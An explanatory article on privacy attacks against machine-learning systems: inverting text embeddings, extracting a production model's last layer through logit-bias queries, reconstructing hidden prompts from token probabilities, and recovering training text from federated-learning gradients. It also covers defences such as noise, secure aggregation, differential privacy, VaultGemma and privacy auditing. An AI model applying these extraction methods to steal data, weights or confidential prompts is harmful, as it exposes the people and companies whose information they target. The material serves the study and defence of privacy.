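An embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 or 1,536 of them, that represents a piece of text. An embedding model computes the list and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A hospital can use the same model to embed all its notes and a doctor's query, then return the notes whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Many organisations rent a vector database to do this searching, and send the company that runs it the embeddings without the text.

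Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, asked what someone with access to such a database could recover. Their attacker knows which embedding model φ made a stolen embedding e, and can run that model on any text. The goal is to find the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_x \cos(\phi(x),\,e)$$

Nobody can try every possible text, so their attack, Vec2Text, learns to guess and then correct the guess.

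1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages and trains a language model to write each passage from its embedding. Given the stolen embedding, this model produces a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
3. A second language model, the corrector, takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a better guess.
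4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 50 rounds.

In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right month and year, and its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

Re-embedding matters a great deal. In a separate comparison, a corrector that could see the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while one that could not recovered 4.2%. The attack can even start from random words and do about as well. It works best when the attacker also tries several corrections in each round and keeps those that come closest to the target:

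| Text | Embedding model | First guess exact | After 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 32 tokens | GTR-base (open) | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Thirty-two tokens is about 24 words, and exact recovery becomes rare as texts get longer. Databases often hold much longer passages, so the 92% figure is a poor guide to what a thief would get from a typical database. An inexact copy can still do harm. On clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented patient names, the attack recovered 26% of notes exactly but 89% of full names.

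In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) re-ran the Wikipedia test and recovered 94% of texts exactly. They used the trained attack models that Morris and colleagues had released, so the result confirms the measurement but doesn't show that someone else could train the attack equally well. They also tried the attack on leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Against ada-002, it recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, though it hadn't been trained on passwords.

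Newer commercial embedding models also leak their input text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalisation, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts from the OpenAI embeddings and 31.6% from Mistral's. For general instructions, the rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. The health prompts may have been easier because many follow a formula such as "What are the symptoms of...", so these results are weak evidence about clinical notes. The attack used only five rounds of correction with one candidate each, and an attacker who used more would probably recover more text.

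### Attacking embeddings with less access

An attacker using Vec2Text needs one to five million pairs of texts and embeddings, which anyone who can query the embedding model can make. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million 70-token passages cost $35. The main obstacles are knowing which model made the embeddings and being able to use it.

An attacker may be able to identify a search system's embedding model from the search results alone. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) send the system odd queries, such as random strings of letters, and record which documents it returns. They then run the same queries with each candidate model on their own copy of the document collection, and eliminate every candidate that retrieves a different set. The attack works even if the system hides the order of the results, but the documents must be public and the right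 model must be among the candidates.

Other attacks need less training. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, because it trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings and then learns how to convert the victim's embeddings to match. ZSInvert, from *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), doesn't require training a new inversion model for every embedding model. A general language model writes candidate texts, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The recovered text can have the same meaning as the original but different words.

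These attacks still need either access to the embedding model or some leaked material to calibrate against. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has a large set of stolen embeddings from an unknown model and a different embedding model to experiment with, but no text that matches any of the stolen embeddings.

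Two embedding models may represent the same sentence with very different lists of numbers, but sentences that are close together in one model's embeddings tend to be close together in the other's. The attack, vec2vec, uses this shared structure to learn a translation from the unknown model's embeddings to the known model's. Like the image generators used to reconstruct faces, the translator trains against a discriminator until the discriminator can't distinguish its output from real embeddings. This training alone could produce realistic embeddings with the wrong meanings, so the translator is also penalised if translating there and back changes an embedding, or if texts that were close together end up far apart.

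Jha and colleagues trained the translators on a million embeddings from each model, using different texts for each. They then translated embeddings of 65,536 new texts, in batches of 8,192. For 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of models, the nearest real embedding in the batch belonged to the same text. Six of the twenty results are weak evidence, because those embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other fourteen, untranslated embeddings hardly ever matched, so the matches were due to the translation.

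Translation worked much less well on patient records, which differ from the Wikipedia-based text used in training. One pair of models still matched 60% of records, but another matched only 1%. Jha and colleagues say that translated embeddings reveal enough to classify documents and infer attributes, which is much weaker than recovering the text word for word. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later replaced the translation networks with a linear map and reported competitive results with far less computing.

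### The price of blurring an embedding

Morris and colleagues tested a simple defence that adds Gaussian noise to every number in an embedding. A little noise should hurt the attacker more than the user, because recovering exact words depends on fine detail, while search needs only a rough position. With a standard deviation of 0.01, average search quality across 15 collections fell by about 2%, while the attack's BLEU score, which measures overlap in short runs of words, fell to 13% of its original value.

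The loss in search quality varied between datasets and was about 6% on one collection of news articles. There is also little room to add more noise. In 768 dimensions, noise of 0.01 moves an embedding by about 0.28, while noise of 0.1 moves it by about 2.8, more than the embedding's own length. According to the paper's text, search still works with noise of 0.1, but its full results show that search quality fell to almost zero.

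The attack in this test was trained only on clean embeddings, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that adapts to the noise. The attacker can query the embedding model but gets a noisy embedding every time. Training Vec2Text on noisy embeddings doesn't help much, because the corrector compares a noisy target with a noisy guess. The two errors combine, so even a perfect guess appears to be about 0.39 away from the target.

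Wang and colleagues therefore put a denoising network in front of Vec2Text. The attacker has no clean embeddings to train it on, but a statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the denoiser's expected error using only the noisy embeddings and the size of the noise. The attacker can measure that size to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times. These are the BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with noise of 0.01 in every row but the first:

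| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean embeddings | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Vec2Text trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| With the denoiser | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The denoiser recovered more than 70% of the clean score on both models. At twice the noise, the attack on GTR-base still scored 0.40, although it had been trained on the lower noise level. The noise still gives some protection, but much less than the first test suggested. An attacker with the embedding model's weights could get clean embeddings of any training text, and might do even better.

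Rounding the numbers is another option. Seputis and colleagues stored each number with only 8 bits, which allows 256 different values. On a collection of debate arguments, the attack's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 out of 100, with no measurable change in search quality. On questions from the website Quora, the score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They did not retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, which an attacker can easily do. This test therefore has the same flaw as the first noise test, and the result isn't reliable until someone has tried the retrained attack.

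Some designs multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this gives no protection, because the attacker can rescale each embedding to length 1. For now, the safest policy is to protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, as Morris and colleagues recommend.

### How output scores reveal the width of a model

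To compute the probabilities of the next token, the main body of a language model first turns the prompt into a hidden vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector it is computed from.

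Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden vector has two numbers. Each token has two weights, and its score is the first weight times the first hidden number plus the second weight times the second.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Scores for prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Scores for prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
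| Scores for prompt C, hidden vector (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

A customer sees only the scores. The row for prompt C is the row for B minus the row for A, and the scores for any other prompt are also a combination of those two rows. The matrix's rank, which is the number of independent rows, is therefore 2, so the customer can tell that the hidden vector has two numbers.

On a real model, the attacker collects scores for more prompts than the hidden vector could have numbers and puts them in a matrix, with one row per prompt. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. The number of singular values before a sharp drop is the hidden width. The same calculation recovers the last layer's weights, but not which coordinates the model uses internally,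 because mixing the hidden numbers reversibly and undoing the mixing in the weights would give exactly the same scores.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score to encourage or ban particular words. A large bias pushes an unlikely token into the top five. The attacker reads that token's log-probability, subtracts the bias, and compares the result with a fixed reference token's log-probability, which cancels the effect of the softmax. Repeating this for every token gives the full list of scores.

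"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" extracted the entire last layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. It also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, but withheld the number, and estimated that extracting that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack shows that a paying customer can copy some of the exact weights a company keeps secret, though it doesn't reveal the other layers or any training data.

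OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the attack, and OpenAI no longer lets customers combine bias and probabilities in this way. Removing the probabilities would not fully stop the leak, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just starts to choose it, and infer the token's score from the bias required. This takes many more queries, so the restriction mainly makes the attack more expensive. Adding noise to the scores, or rounding them heavily, would make the drop in the singular values harder to detect, but it would also make the probabilities less useful to honest customers.

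Token probabilities can reveal the prompt too, which matters if a company puts confidential instructions before each user's message. In *Language Model Inversion* (2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, and recovered 27% of prompts exactly from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. A company therefore has good reasons to withhold probabilities, but doing so also stops a novelist or publisher from running most membership tests.

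### Reading a record from a gradient

Federated learning lets organisations or devices train a model together without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to each participant, called a client, which computes an update on its own data and sends it back. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model, and starts another round. Each update is one gradient in the simplest version, but in the more common one, federated averaging, each client takes several training steps before sending its update.

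Keeping the data at home gives less privacy than one might expect, because a gradient can contain the data it came from. Suppose the first layer of a network is linear. It takes a record x and computes y = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises with output $y_i$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ changes $y_i$ at a rate of $x_j$, while raising the bias $b_i$ changes $y_i$ at a rate of 1. The gradients are therefore

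$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}=g_i\,x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}=g_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x_j=\frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial \ell/\partial b_i}.$$

For example, a patient's record might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), and one of the layer's outputs might have g = 0.4. The client sends a weight gradient of (0.28, 0.08, 0.20) and a bias gradient of 0.4 for that output. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the record exactly. The server can do this without training, guessing or knowledge of the patient, as long as g is not zero for at least one output.

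With two patients in the batch, each gradient is the sum of their contributions. If the second record is (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) and has g = 0.2, the weight gradient becomes (0.30, 0.26, 0.26) and the bias gradient 0.6. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives about (0.50, 0.43, 0.43), a weighted average that matches neither patient's record. (Averaging the gradients instead of adding them gives the same ratio.) Other outputs of the layer weight the two patients differently, so their records may still be recoverable, but not by a single division.

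### Gradient matching

For larger batches and more complicated networks, the attacker can search for data that would have produced the update. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this approach in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker starts with random data x′, computes the gradient that the model would produce on it, and adjusts the data to bring that gradient closer to the observed one, G:

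$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell(x';\theta)-G\rVert^2$$

This resembles model inversion, except that the target is an update computed from particular records, so a good match can reveal the records themselves.

Larger batches make the search harder because the attacker has to reconstruct more data from an update of the same size, and very different batches may produce almost the same average gradient. Extra local training steps also make it harder. As *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, the server then has only the model it sent out and the model that came back, and each step in between used a different gradient. The paper's attack approximates the whole path between the two models from a few points along it.

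Local steps are not a dependable defence, however. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacked image models trained by clients that each held 16 private images and took two to eight local steps. More steps generally made reconstruction harder, but one attack, when given extra spatial cues, kept getting better as the number of steps grew.

Text is harder to recover than images because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but not a word, and because one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing attacks may therefore understate the risk. Like the attack on output scores, an earlier attack called DAGER uses rank, which lets it avoid gradient matching. A layer's weight gradient is a sum with one term per token, so with few tokens it spans only a small part of the space of possible directions. The attacker can check whether a candidate word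 lies in that part. Once the number of tokens reaches the hidden width, the gradient can span the whole space, and then every word passes the check.

### Private sentences from an average

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) reports an attack that works beyond DAGER's limit. It recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences exactly, from averaged updates with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden width. The limit had seemed to protect updates averaged over many clients, because they easily contain more tokens than the hidden width.

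The attacker is an ordinary client who follows the rules and never sees anyone else's update. Each client receives the model before and after a round, and the difference between the two, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient. The attacker then removes their own contribution. If c clients took part, the average over the others is

$$R=\frac{c\,G-G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

The attacker next finds out which words the others used. In some language models, the table of input embeddings gets a gradient only in the rows of tokens that appeared in the text, so the non-zero rows identify those tokens. The attacker then builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. The attack chooses each token using the probability the model assigns to the sentence and the gradient of the last layer, which holds traces of the text that came before each token.

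Most candidate sentences are wrong. For each one, the attacker computes the gradient that training on it would have produced, and tests whether this gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength for several of the sentence's tokens. When sentences pass, the attacker subtracts their gradients from the average. This exposes other sentences, so the attacker repeats the search until no new sentence passes.

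In one test, four clients each held 32 snippets of film reviews, up to 16 tokens long. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 snippets, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. The attack recovered nothing without the last-layer gradient, and 48 snippets without the score for natural language. On emails from the energy company Enron, it recovered names, phone numbers and a street address. Smaller tests on two models took between half a minute and about 19 minutes on a single graphics processor.

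The 80% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The main attack assumes that each client computes one gradient and that the server takes a plain average. The researchers report the same recovery in 20 set-ups with different numbers of local steps and learning rates.
- The clients train all the model's weights, whereas many companies fine-tune with LoRA.
- The full attack works only on models with a "parallel-residual" design, such as Pythia and GPT-J. In these, part of the first block processes each token without using its neighbours, which lets the attacker separate the tokens' contributions.
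- The texts are short. On longer Enron emails, recovery dropped sharply when the limit rose to 96 tokens, and a third of the sentences that passed the check were wrong.

On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, but only 38 were exact. On Mistral-7B, a larger model, it recovered 7 snippets in a small test. Other designs therefore leak too, but the results are far below 80%.

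The earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences in any test, even well below DAGER's limit, but this overstates the new attack's advantage. DAGER can't recover the last token of a text in this kind of training, so a sentence that was otherwise perfect counted as a failure. The new attack still did better in almost all settings on scores that give credit for partial matches.

### Defending the updates

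Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three phones have updates of 5, 2 and 4. The first and second agree on 7, the first and third on −3, and the second and third on 10. In each pair, the earlier phone adds the number and the later one subtracts it. The phones send 5 + 7 − 3 = 9, 2 − 7 + 10 = 5 and 4 + 3 − 10 = −3. Each number looks random to the server, but the three add up to 11, the true total.

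This prevents the server from dividing one client's weight gradient by its bias gradient, but it doesn't stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, which uses only the average that every client must receive to continue training. A dishonest server may also get around secure aggregation. In *Robbing the Fed* (2021), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues had the server insert an extra linear layer into the model before sending it out. Each unit in the layer measures the same property of a record, such as an image's average brightness, but responds only above its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring units leaves only the contributions of records that fall between their thresholds. If there is just one such record, dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients recovers it exactly, even from a sum over many clients.

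Larger batches and more clients do help. With 512 snippets of up to eight tokens in the average, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 43.2% when they added clients and 40.8% when they enlarged each client's batch, so the total number of sentences seems to matter more than how many clients share them. With the largest averages they tested, recovery approached zero. But a better attack can overcome a limit like this. DAGER stops working when the total number of tokens reaches the hidden width. The new attack depends instead on the number of different tokens and on a wider layer of the network, so it can handle much larger averages.

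Clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length, still left all 100 snippets recoverable, probably because it keeps a gradient's direction and the attack estimates the strength of each sentence anyway. Running the model with less precise arithmetic didn't help either, and the attack recovered 103 snippets instead of 100. That test did not round the shared updates themselves, so it doesn't show whether rounding them would help.

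The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average gradient before updating the model. In the first round, the rescaling keeps little more than the sign of each entry, so the relative sizes that the attack relies on are mostly lost. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

Gaussian noise also reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. However, this attack is easy to disrupt because it accepts a sentence only if the gradients match almost perfectly, and the paper reports no version adapted to the noise. Noise may therefore have defeated the checking step while leaving much of the text recoverable. The same happened with embeddings, where noise appeared to protect the text until Wang and colleagues added a denoiser. The experiment also measured only how many sentences the attack recovered,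 not how much accuracy the trained model would lose. Differential privacy limits each client's or record's influence and matches the noise to that limit, so its protection does not depend on a particular attack.

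## VaultGemma: training with a privacy guarantee and checking it

Differential privacy compares two versions of a training set that differ by one record. Training involves chance, because the computer draws batches at random and, in private training, also adds random noise. Each version of the data could therefore produce many different models. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing the record hardly changes how likely any result is. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

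$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, in either order, and for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record outright with probability δ would satisfy the definition even with ε = 0, so δ has to be tiny compared with one divided by the number of records.

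### From a guarantee to a limit on attacks

Suppose D contains a patient's record and D′ does not, and let S be all the models for which some membership attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

If δ is negligible, the highest possible true-positive rates are:

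| ε | e^ε | At 0.01% false positives | At 0.1% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.55% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% | No limit | No limit |

For ε = 8 and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models outside S gives a second limit of 99.97%, which rules out very little.

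These rates describe repeated training runs with one fixed record, so the limit protects the most unusual patient as much as the average one. It also covers extraction, because an attacker who could extract a record would know that the model had trained on it. Unlike refusals and filters, the limit still holds after someone fine-tunes the model or finds a clever prompt, because anything computed from the model without going back to the data has the same guarantee.

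### Clip, add noise, keep count

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Each step works as follows:

1. The computer draws a batch by including each example independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a limit c to length c without changing its direction.
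4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc to every entry of the sum.
5. It updates the weights using the noisy sum.

Here is one step for a model with two weights and a batch of two examples, with c = 1 and σ = 1:

| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Example B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
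| Sum | | | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Noise drawn | | | (−0.5, 0.7) |
| Noisy sum | | | (0.4, 1.1) |

With a step size of 0.1, the weights change by −0.04 and −0.11. Removing Example A would have changed the clipped sum to (0.3, −0.4), moving it by 1 unit. Without clipping, removing A would have moved the sum by 5 units. Clipping limits each example's effect on the sum to 1 unit, and the noise is about that large, so someone who sees the noisy sum can't reliably tell whether A was in the batch.

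In a batch of two, the noise also hides anything useful. In a batch of half a million, what the examples have in common adds up to far more than the noise, while each example still contributes at most 1. Private training therefore needs very large batches. A drawback of clipping is that it shrinks large gradients the most, and these tend to come from unusual examples.

Every step leaks a little, and the leaks add up. Steinke and colleagues give a simple formula for the total cost of ℓ steps:

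$$\check\varepsilon=\ell\cdot\ln\!\left(1+q^2\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)\right)$$

This privacy loss is measured in Rényi differential privacy, a related scale that software can convert to ε and δ. With q = 1%, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, the loss is 0.17. No membership attack could then be right more than about 61% of the time when half the candidates are members. Doubling the number of steps doubles the loss, halving q cuts it to a quarter, and doubling the noise cuts it to about a sixth. The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, although most real attackers see only the finished model.

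Two procedures with the same ε and δ can carry different risks, because each procedure satisfies a curve of guarantees and the pair is only one point on it. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this when people choose their own ε. Some systems give people with a strict ε a lower chance of entering each batch, then keep the batch size constant by raising everyone else's chance. A person's real risk therefore depends on what other people choose. In the experiments, attackers who chose values of ε strategically increased the risk for 62% of the people they targeted, without breaking anyone's formal guarantee.

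### A billion weights at ε = 2

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used the same 13-trillion-token training mixture as for the earlier Gemma 2.

Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with a noise multiplier σ of 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences in each batch. This came to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through a mixture of that size. Google chose short sequences because they take less computing, which left more for large batches. To choose the other settings, it first trained many smaller models and worked out how the loss depended on model size, number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. The predicted final loss for VaultGemma was within 1%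 of the actual value.

The guarantee implies a limit on word-for-word extraction. Suppose a model that never trained on a sequence has a 1 in 10³⁵ chance of completing a 50-token passage from it, the rough estimate used earlier for a novel. Training on the sequence can multiply this chance by at most 7.4 and add at most δ, so the total stays below about 1 in 9 billion.

Google also ran the 50-token test for memorisation on about a million samples of training text, counting both exact copies and near-copies that differed by at most 10% in edits. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised some of the text, but the test found no memorised text in VaultGemma. For text that appeared once, the proof is much stronger evidence than this test, which used one prompt per sample and covered a tiny part of the data. The test is more useful for repeated text, which the guarantee protects less well and which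 the sample probably included.

This protection cost a lot of accuracy:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair overall, though GPT-2 is well ahead on HellaSwag. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training on performance, because Gemma 3 is a newer model with a different training recipe.

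Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which has the same data mixture as VaultGemma but twice as many weights. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and had it write the articles. Another language model then split the results into separate claims and checked them against the real articles. These are the average percentages of claims that the articles supported:

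| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma had probably trained on those science articles, but it did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019, before any of them existed. VaultGemma may still have learned from the articles, because GPT-2 XL may have learned about many of the same topics from older sources. The automatic checker is also imperfect. In a related experiment, it agreed only modestly with human annotators about which claims an article supported.

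No larger language model trained from scratch with differential privacy seems to have appeared since. Ramesh and colleagues were still using VaultGemma as their example in September 2026. Other work adds the guarantee only during fine-tuning, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does for a model that suggests code. This takes much less computation, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Google warns in its report that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, since the original model may already have memorised personal information.

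### When a fact appears in many sequences

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. Google packed short documents into one sequence and split long documents across several. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit.

The guarantee weakens when the same information appears in k sequences, as it does for patients who have several X-rays. For the k sequences together, ε becomes kε, and δ also grows. A phone number in four of VaultGemma's training sequences therefore has a guarantee of ε = 8. For a document sampled seven times, the multiplier e^ε becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. A 100,000-word novel fills about 130 sequences, so the guarantee can't usefully assure its author that the model shows no trace of the book.

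These figures are worst cases, and the real leakage may be far smaller. Removing duplicates before packing would help with exact copies, but the same fact can recur in different words. A guarantee for each person would be better, but a developer would need to know which sequences mention each person, and that is hardly possible for a web crawl.

Differential privacy can stop a model from learning facts that many documents share, which a useful model needs, as well as private details. Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it by training GPT-2 on invented statements about the capitals of invented places, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass,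 or 900 times in all.

The experiment had only five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which can answer some trivia questions despite an ε of 2. How much a model can learn at a given ε depends heavily on the batch size and the amount of data. But the experiment does show that a model trained with differential privacy may not learn a fact that appears only a few times in its training data.

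A private model can also make false claims about things it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when GPT-J was trained. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7% of its claims about the AI topics were correct, compared with 31.6% at ε = 8 and 32.9% before fine-tuning. The private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes a wrong name or date more likely. If a hospital used such a model to draft notes, an invented diagnosis could be as harmful as a leaked one.

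### Auditing the guarantee

The ε in a technical report is an upper limit on leakage, and it holds only if the proof is right and the code matches the proof. An audit measures leakage from below. The auditor plants a canary, an artificial record that should be easy to detect, in the training data of some models and leaves it out of others. The auditor then runs a membership attack and rearranges the attack limit:

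$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If this lower limit is above the claimed ε, something is wrong. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) caught an error this way when they audited a training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its designers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21, a guarantee about thirty times stronger than the previous best.

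For the canary, they took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and answered "member" whenever the loss on the canary was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. With ε = 0.21, the true-positive rate could be at most about 1.2 times the false-positive rate, but it was 28 times as high. To allow for luck, they lowered the true-positive rate to 4.491% and raised the false-positive rate to 0.274%, which gives

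$$\ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274}\approx 2.79 .$$

The real ε was therefore at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with less than a one in ten billion chance that this conclusion was wrong. They note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The cause was a division by the batch size in the wrong place. The software averaged the loss over the batch, so each example's gradient was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. The code then also divided the noise by 4,096, which would have been correct if clipping had come before the division. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of nearly the same mistake.

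Like any other failed attack, a failure to detect a canary would not have proved the guarantee true. Audits that look only at inputs and outputs also struggle with software that chains many components, so *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a grey-box "privacy debugger" that developers can use while they write the code.

### One training run

Training VaultGemma a thousand times to audit it would be impractical, but Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit a model in a single training run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model, and scores each canary. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

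If the procedure has a guarantee of ε and δ is negligible, each guess can be right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor can treat the canaries almost as if each had its own training run. For example, suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. With ε = 1, there should be about 731 correct guesses at most, give or take 14, so 800 rules it out. The largest ε that the auditor can reject with 95% confidence is about 1.25.

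They tested the audit on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries:

| ε from the proof | Lower limit from the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries reduced accuracy only slightly, from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. But the auditor had powers that few attackers have, which included seeing every intermediate version of the weights and inserting artificial gradients. When the auditor could insert only images and see only the finished model, the limits were weaker, and adding more ordinary training data weakened them further. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the true confidence is somewhat below 95%.

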